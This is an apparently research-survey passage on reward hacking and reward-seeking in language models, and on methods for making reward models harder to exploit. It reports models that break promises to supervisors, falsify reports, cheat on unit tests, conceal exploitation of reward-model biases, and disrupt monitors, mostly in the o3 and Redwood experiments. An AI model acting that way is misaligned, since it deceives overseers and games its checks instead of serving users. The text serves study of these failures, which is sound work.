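A policy that learns by trial and error finds a flaw in the reward model only if it happens to write a response that benefits from the flaw. It learns a habit that suits one reward model, such as padding its responses. If developers switch to a reward model that penalizes padding, the policy keeps padding until further training removes the habit.

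A policy that reasons about its grader starts from a belief about what earns reward. It can write a kind of response it has never tried, and it can change its behaviour as soon as the belief changes. Repairing one flaw in the reward model doesn't stop the policy from reasoning this way. Such reasoning also weakens checks that rely on the starting policy's responses, such as the covariance formula, because the eventual failure may not appear in any sample.

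OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. A policy can do this and then ignore its conclusions. Reward-seeking is a narrower term for acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader may be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor. A shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the main study on the subject, explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A policy can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

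In one example from that account, a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement because a model may act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, and it may recognize an obvious conflict as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

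Teaching a single belief gave ambiguous results. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership wanted that style too. A model that adopts the grader's preference might likewise assume users share it.

The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

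$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants it, users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users want it, grader doesn't})$$

where each rate is how often that copy's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, they used the difference in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, though less than the original model did. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in how much a model favors a party than at measuring the absolute level.

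### Four checkpoints of one o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

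The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks and one set of longer tasks, but results were mixed on two other sets examined separately.

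The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
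|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much more. The late checkpoint may already have been acting as if completion was what counted.

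Counting explicit remarks about graders would probably have missed the trend, because the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Evidence from inside other models fits the idea that a model can reason about graders without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

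The o3 study is good evidence that a policy can become more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of capability, because the later checkpoints were both more capable and more heavily trained to earn reward. It also covers only one run and mostly short coding tasks. The study is therefore compatible with the 2022 result, which compared policies of different sizes and did not measure their beliefs about the reward model.

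### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If practice at earning reward is the cause, the kind of practice should matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. One such argument, from *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

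A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training covers N kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the policy tries in 10% of attempts. On every kind of task, the policy also tries a general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. Attempts that use either a trick or the general strategy score 0.5 above average.

As in the earlier example of policy gradient training, a strategy's logit initially rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage in score. The rise speeds up as the strategy becomes more common, and becomes rapid after about 1/(probability × advantage) steps, which is 20 for a trick and 20,000 for the general strategy. But a trick's logit rises only when its own kind of task comes up, while the general strategy's rises on every step.

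| Kinds of task | Total steps before the tricks take off | Total steps before the general strategy takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

With 10 kinds of task, the tricks spread first and raise the average score, which removes the general strategy's advantage. With 10,000 kinds and a budget of 50,000 steps, each trick gets about five steps of practice, and only the general strategy has time to become common. The outcome switches when the number of kinds of task, N, equals the ratio of a trick's starting probability to the general strategy's, here 1,000. A general strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many kinds of task, so the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also has a nearly straight boundary.

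The calculation leaves out an important alternative to reward-seeking. Doing the task as intended also works everywhere, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage. Reward-seeking wins only if it starts out more common or if some graders reward something other than what developers want. Where the grader is accurate, the two strategies earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either.

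### What else a policy learns when it exploits a reward

A policy trained with a flawed grader may learn more than how to exploit that grader. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can lead to emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash later looked for this effect in reward models.

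*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated this effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five reinforcement learning runs in each condition. Learning to hack the reward made the models more misaligned on separate tests. Training in environments without the exploitable flaw reduced the problem, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable.

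Inoculation prompting changes how the exploit is described but doesn't remove the reward for it. If the exploit itself caused the wider misalignment, changing the prompt should make little difference. The method's success suggests that much of the harm comes from learning to do what the developers evidently don't want. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar shift, in which a policy comes to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

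Højmark and colleagues connected hacking to reward-seeking more directly, using two models from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on coding tasks checked by unit tests. For one of the coding-style features, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of cheating on tests would not explain the change.

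*Shallow Beliefs* also gives a reason for caution about the method. It tried to prevent the wider misalignment with invented documents instead of prompts. This failed, even though behavioural tests suggested that the models had accepted the intended belief. Fine-tuning on the documents also made the models somewhat more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, mainly on a test of whether they would disrupt a monitor. A belief that seems well established in one test may therefore have little influence elsewhere, and teaching it may have side effects. Neither problem easily explains why the o3 gaps grew mainly when the grader was involved, but both make a small or absent gap hard to interpret.

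### Do these results apply to learned preference models?

Much of this evidence comes from settings where a program calculates the reward. Unit tests checked the work of Redwood's models, and the documents about coding style described an automatic code grader. There are reasons to expect less reward-seeking when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

A unit test has a definite rule that the policy can often see clues to, but a preference model's rule is obscure even to its developers. Christian and colleagues found that leading reward models disagree considerably with one another. A policy reasoning about such a grader therefore has less information about what it rewards. Its best guess may be that the reward model gives high scores to what people like, and acting on that guess would often look the same as serving the user. The two would differ mainly where people approve of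 the wrong thing, such as flattery or unjustified confidence.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. They regard human preferences, AI feedback and programmatic checks as compressed versions of the same complicated goal, with similar weaknesses. There is also some direct evidence. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it began to act on those beliefs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of that model, which exploits the biases of RLHF reward models and conceals this. Because the researchers trained these models to behave this way, the results establish that a policy can pursue a preference model's biases as a goal, but not whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a policy.

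A proper test would vary the reward and the policy separately. Researchers could take three sizes of policy from one family and train each in three ways: against a learned preference model, against programmatic checks, and against checks followed by a preference model. Every run should use the same prompts, which limits the test to tasks that both kinds of reward can score. With three random seeds per combination and four checkpoints per run, this gives 108 checkpoints.

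At each checkpoint, the researchers would teach copies of the policy opposing beliefs about three features, for each pair among the grader, users and developers. This requires 18 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 1,944 in all. At the roughly 20 million tokens per copy that Højmark and colleagues used, the total is about 39 billion tokens, which is feasible for small policies. The features should suit a preference model, such as whether a response uses bullet points or prose, and at least one should matter for honesty, such as whether it admits doubt or sounds certain. Sheshadri and colleagues' model would serve as a positive control. If the method cannot detect reward-seeking in that model, a small gap in other policies would be only weak evidence that they do not seek reward.

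The researchers should also record the gold reward during training by having people rate a sample of the responses. They could fit Gao and colleagues' formula to the smaller policies and use it to predict where the gold reward of the larger ones will peak. If the gold reward of the policies with the largest grader gaps peaks much earlier than predicted, or falls more steeply, then reasoning about the grader has changed the pattern of overoptimization. If the gap grows but the curve matches the prediction, then the policies have become more sensitive to the grader, but this has not yet made the gold reward worse than predicted.

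The policies trained on checks first may matter most in practice, because developers now often combine checks with preference rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1. Even if preference training produces no reward-seeking by itself, a policy might carry it over from the earlier stage. A reward model tested only on policies without that earlier training would then look safer than it is.

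## Whether better reward models remove the failures or postpone them

Researchers have proposed many ways to build better reward models, and nearly all of them help by some measure. But researchers disagree about whether these improvements together could make a reward model safe to optimize, or would only let a developer optimize for longer before the same decline begins. The answer depends largely on whether a method adds independent information about which responses are good or only makes better use of the labels the developer already has.

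### More and cleaner data

Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, compared with the 100,000 that Gao and colleagues used. It did very well on benchmarks and had the highest average score in the RewardBench 2 paper. Good data can also make up for a model's smaller size. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on RewardHackBench, where a model has to score a good answer above a hacked one. On most kinds of hack, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

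Cleaner labels also reduce reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, some with accurate labels and some with 25% label noise. Best-of-n sampling led to more reward hacking when the labels were noisy and when there were fewer of them.

Every model tested in *HARVE* did poorly on at least one kind of hack. When the hack was to remove an answer's hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that led RewardBench 2 also scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers in nearly every case, so training on 26 million preference pairs evidently did not teach it to reject text unlike its training data. If the achievable gain grows like √log M, where M is the number of training pairs, going from 100,000 pairs to 26 million raises it by only about 22%.

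### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. The members usually share a base model and training data and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

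Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Off-topic answer | 7, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Padded list | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first model scores the off-topic answer above the good one, and averaging corrects this because the other four models don't make the same mistake. If the first model had given the off-topic answer 15 points, the average would be 2.2 and the off-topic answer would win, but its lowest score would still be −1. None of these methods helps with the padded list. All five models overrate it, so its average and lowest scores are both too high, and there is no disagreement to penalize.

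Shared errors also determine how long an ensemble's protection lasts. In the earlier example, 1 response in 1,000 was bad but got the top score, and best-of-1,000 sampling returned a bad response 63% of the time. Suppose five reward models each have flaws this common, but only a tenth of those flaws are shared by all five. If the system uses the lowest score, only the shared flaws can be exploited, and they affect 1 response in 10,000. The risk falls to 9.5% at 1,000 samples but returns to 63% at 10,000, so the ensemble has postponed the failure by 2.3 nats of KL. If the five models' flaws were fully independent, only 1 response in 10¹⁵ would exploit all five models, and the failure would be gone for practical purposes.

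*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for ensembles that average their members' rewards. As the number of members n grows, the policy's true reward approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the members' errors cancel on average, the limit is the true reward the policy would get by optimizing a perfect reward model. Adding members doesn't remove a bias they all share, so in that case the limit is the true reward from optimizing the biased average.

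#### Two experiments with different results

The first study of ensembles in RLHF, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), had encouraging results. It repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five small proxies. With 25% label noise, best-of-n sampling reached a final gold reward up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single proxy. The study observed no overoptimization with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even at 12,500 samples, but plain averaging did overoptimize when the labels were noisy.

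Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. The rules' benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, but using more than four or five ensemble members brought little further improvement.

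Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on new preference pairs. But in best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

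This diversity improved the ensembles. When the 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to pick summaries, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Pretraining several models for an ensemble is expensive. A developer could instead use base models from different companies, but the ensemble's members would still share any bias in the preference data.

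Even the more diverse ensembles failed to stop five reward hacks. Lists appeared in about 8% of the helpfulness data, equally often in preferred and rejected responses, but in about half of the trained policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. In each case, the ensemble's members all scored the hack as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but are overconfident far from their training data, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error.

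The results differ partly because the two experiments contain different errors. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to define the correct labels and then flipped labels at random, so their data could not contain a systematic human bias. When human labels contain such a bias, every ensemble member trained on them learns it. The choice of judge also mattered. In Eisenstein and colleagues' policies, a language model that had not seen the preference data found more reward hacking than a large reward model trained on the same data did.

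Developers can also be cautious with a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling without retraining the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues used a softened form of best-of-n that does not always return the top-scoring response. With a well-chosen setting, true reward reached the same maximum as with ordinary best-of-n, then stayed nearly flat instead of falling. But choosing that setting takes some knowledge of the true reward.

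### Averaging weights and narrowing the hidden state

Running five reward models takes five times the compute of running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' weights instead of their scores, producing a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained language model, because otherwise their weights don't correspond. To make the models differ, *WARM* varies the training settings, the order of the data and the fine-tuned checkpoint each one starts from.

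Averaging the weights of several reward models can suppress a quirk more strongly than averaging their scores. In a toy model, a feature affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next layer rewards it. If one model in five has learned a quirk, averaging the scores leaves the quirk at 1/5 of its strength. Averaging the weights reduces both the detection and the reward to 1/5, so the quirk is left at 1/25. Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging reduces the memorization of wrong labels, while an ordinary ensemble memorizes them. This is consistent with the results of Coste and colleagues, who saw overoptimization when they averaged scores under noisy labels. But neither method weakens a quirk that all five models have learned.

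On summarization, a policy trained with WARM, which averages several reward models, beat a policy trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the study's own reference standard. Averaging ten models instead of two or six raised the reference reward and delayed its collapse. In iterated RLHF, however, Wolf and colleagues found no clear advantage in averaging the successive reward models.

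Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to keep irrelevant features out of the score with an information bottleneck. Their reward model first compresses the prompt and response into a short random code S, then computes the score from S alone. If X is the text and Y the preference label, training maximizes

$$I(S;Y) \;-\; \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another, and this β sets the strength of the compression. The first term rewards a code that predicts the label, and the second penalizes anything else the code contains about the text.

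In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward kept rising with InfoRM but fell with a standard reward model. On a set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's response in 54.5% of cases and the response of a policy trained with a standard reward model in 12.0%, with the rest tied. InfoRM's lead over a standard reward model with a KL penalty was smaller, at 49.0% to 19.5%. Overoptimized responses also show up as outliers among InfoRM's codes, so a developer may be able to stop training when many of them appear, without needing a gold model.

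The bottleneck's weakness is that it filters information by its relevance to the labels rather than to quality. If labellers favour long answers, length helps to predict the labels, so training encourages the code to keep it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a later method, inspired by the bottleneck, that targets such biases separately. It aims to handle several at once, including nonlinear ones that a correction along a single direction in the hidden state would miss.

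### Training on failures

One way to add information is to find responses that fool the reward model and train it to reject them. Adv-RM, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores lower, then adds them to the target's training data. The auditing work found that such repairs can also help with ordinary policy training.

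*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) turns the search for errors into a game between two language models. One writes a response, and the other writes an alternative meant to make an ensemble disagree about which is better. As the first model learns to write responses that leave little room for disagreement, the second has to look for less obvious weaknesses. In small experiments with a synthetic reference, the trained models produced more comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and its average reversed the reference preference. People could then label these comparisons. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's members may also agree on an incorrect preference. The game, like the ensemble itself, relies on disagreement as a sign of error, so it gives the models no reason to look for these cases.

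In robotics, the shortage of failures is more basic. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared how three reward models and people ranked real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects but only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three models' scores kept rising as the lid approached the table.

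They attribute this to datasets that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Failed attempts take time to record and can damage the robot, and researchers usually filter them out. One of the three reward models had been trained on artificial failures made by shuffling or altering recordings of successes, but these don't look much like real collisions or spills. When Tian and colleagues added videos of real failures to the prompt of a GPT-5-based reward model, its judgments matched people's more often and it made fewer serious false positives. They haven't yet shown that training on such videos produces a reward model that stays reliable when a policy is optimized against it.

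Language models can easily produce bad text, so the training data for text reward models already includes many bad examples. It lacks the examples that a policy will produce later, when it is optimized against the reward model.

### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

The reward model could change as the policy's responses change. Iterated RLHF does this with fresh labels. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, avoid the labelling cost with a method called R2M. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states along with the text, and retrains a small part of the reward model at every step while its underlying language model stays frozen.

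R2M raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without R2M. The gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length, so longer answers may account for part of the uncorrected gain. On summaries, the gain was 6.3 points.

For each prompt, R2M's update treats the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new preference pair. This may help the reward model keep distinguishing between responses as they grow more alike. But if the highest-scoring response is a hack, the update trains the reward model to prefer the hack even more. In the ensemble example, the padded list would become the "preferred" response, and either the off-topic answer or the good one would become the "rejected" response. R2M adds information about what the policy is doing, but not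 about which of its responses people would like.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Some errors come from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even with unlimited labels.

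A general preference model takes both responses as input and returns the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent the cycle. A developer can then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

The flexibility of a general preference model makes estimation errors larger. For 100 responses to one prompt, a Bradley–Terry model has to learn 99 score differences, while a fully general model has to learn 4,950 probabilities. With the same labels, the general model has much less evidence for each probability, so its error bounds are wider unless it can assume some pattern that links the pairs. Formenti and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit errors in a general preference model too. Switching to a general model is worthwhile only if preference cycles cause more error than the extra uncertainty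 does.

### Rubrics and programs that check answers

When a program can check an answer, the result of the check is largely independent of the preferences that labellers and reward models share. The reward for solving an equation, for example, depends on whether the solution is correct, not on how confident or well formatted it is.

A reward computed by a program protects only what the program checks. Redwood Research's models, for example, learned to cheat on unit tests. Pan and colleagues add that this kind of reward usually comes only at the end of a response, so it does not show which step was wrong.

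A rubric for an open-ended task lists separate requirements for a good response, such as naming a drug's main side effects, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. This makes the judgement easier to inspect, but a policy can still exploit a weak judge, as the earlier experiment with rubrics showed.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey these sources of reward and newer ones, such as agreement among a model's own answers. They conclude that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. This conclusion also fits the other remedies. Weight averaging, bottlenecks and R2M mostly reuse information already in the labels, while new labels, real failures and programmatic checks can correct an error that every reward model shares.

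### The case that failures will shrink

The coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted to their curves changed smoothly with reward-model size, and using an ensemble adds to the gains from size and data. Together, these gains can move the peak a long way. In the earlier made-up example, halving one coefficient moved it to 200 billion samples.

The theory offers some support for this view. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in the reward model changes the policy that solves the RLHF objective through the factor

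$$e^{\,\text{error}/\beta}$$

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. A developer who halves every error can therefore halve β without making this factor larger. No developer needs a reward model that withstands unlimited optimization. If the decline begins far beyond the amount anyone would use, and developers can predict where, then postponing the failure is as good as removing it.

### The case that any imperfect reward model eventually fails

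Even a small remaining error can be dangerous. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, scoring a response one point too high multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Better methods remove random errors first and leave shared ones, which a policy can still learn to exploit.

Reinforcement learning may also reach a postponed failure with little extra training. If a failure is postponed by 2.3 nats, best-of-n sampling needs ten times as many samples to reach it. But in the unpenalized reinforcement learning runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so going from 25 nats to 27.3 would take only about 5% more steps.

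Preference labels can also leave very large errors uncorrected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the error can grow without limit even when a reward model fits its comparisons perfectly, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. For example, score gaps of 10 and 20 both predict the labeller's choice with near certainty, and their losses differ by less than 0.0001. At β = 1, however, a gap of 10 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 22,000, while a gap of 20 multiplies them by 485 million. Labels that record the size of a preference might reduce this error.

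The case for postponement is sometimes overstated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Khalaf and colleagues as having proved that the true reward inevitably declines under aggressive optimization, but the theorem also allows it to keep rising. For remedies that reuse the same labels, however, the evidence fits postponement better. Eisenstein and colleagues found hacks that no member of an ensemble detected, and averaging more models in WARM delayed the collapse. Few experiments have applied enough optimization to show whether remedies that add independent evidence remove the failures or postpone them.

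### Measurements that would separate the two

The most direct test is to measure how the peak in the reference score moves as reward models improve. Researchers could train reward models on 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million pairs, with and without each remedy, and optimize policies well past the amount developers normally use. The reference scores should come from experts or programs that played no part in training. The researchers would then use the results from the three smaller datasets to predict where the peak occurs for the largest one and how far the score falls after it. The results would favour the first case if the predictions are accurate and the peak moves out faster than developers increase optimization, and the second if the peak stops moving. Each remedy also needs a control that adds the same amount of ordinary data, as in the RewardExplainer experiment.

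A second measurement would estimate how much error reward models have in common. Researchers could build ensembles of 1, 4, 16 and 64 reward models from different base models, datasets and groups of labellers, and have experts check the responses that every member scores highly. If the share of bad responses keeps falling towards zero as the ensemble grows, the errors are mostly independent. If it levels off at, say, 2%, adding more models of the same kind cannot remove the remaining errors.

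It would also help to know how many flaws remain after a repair. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, two teams could search the same reward model for flaws independently and count how many they both find. If each team finds 100 distinct flaws and 50 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50, or 200. If only 2 appear on both, it is 5,000. The estimate will usually be too low because both teams find the easy flaws first, but repeating it after each round of adversarial training would show whether the number of flaws is falling.
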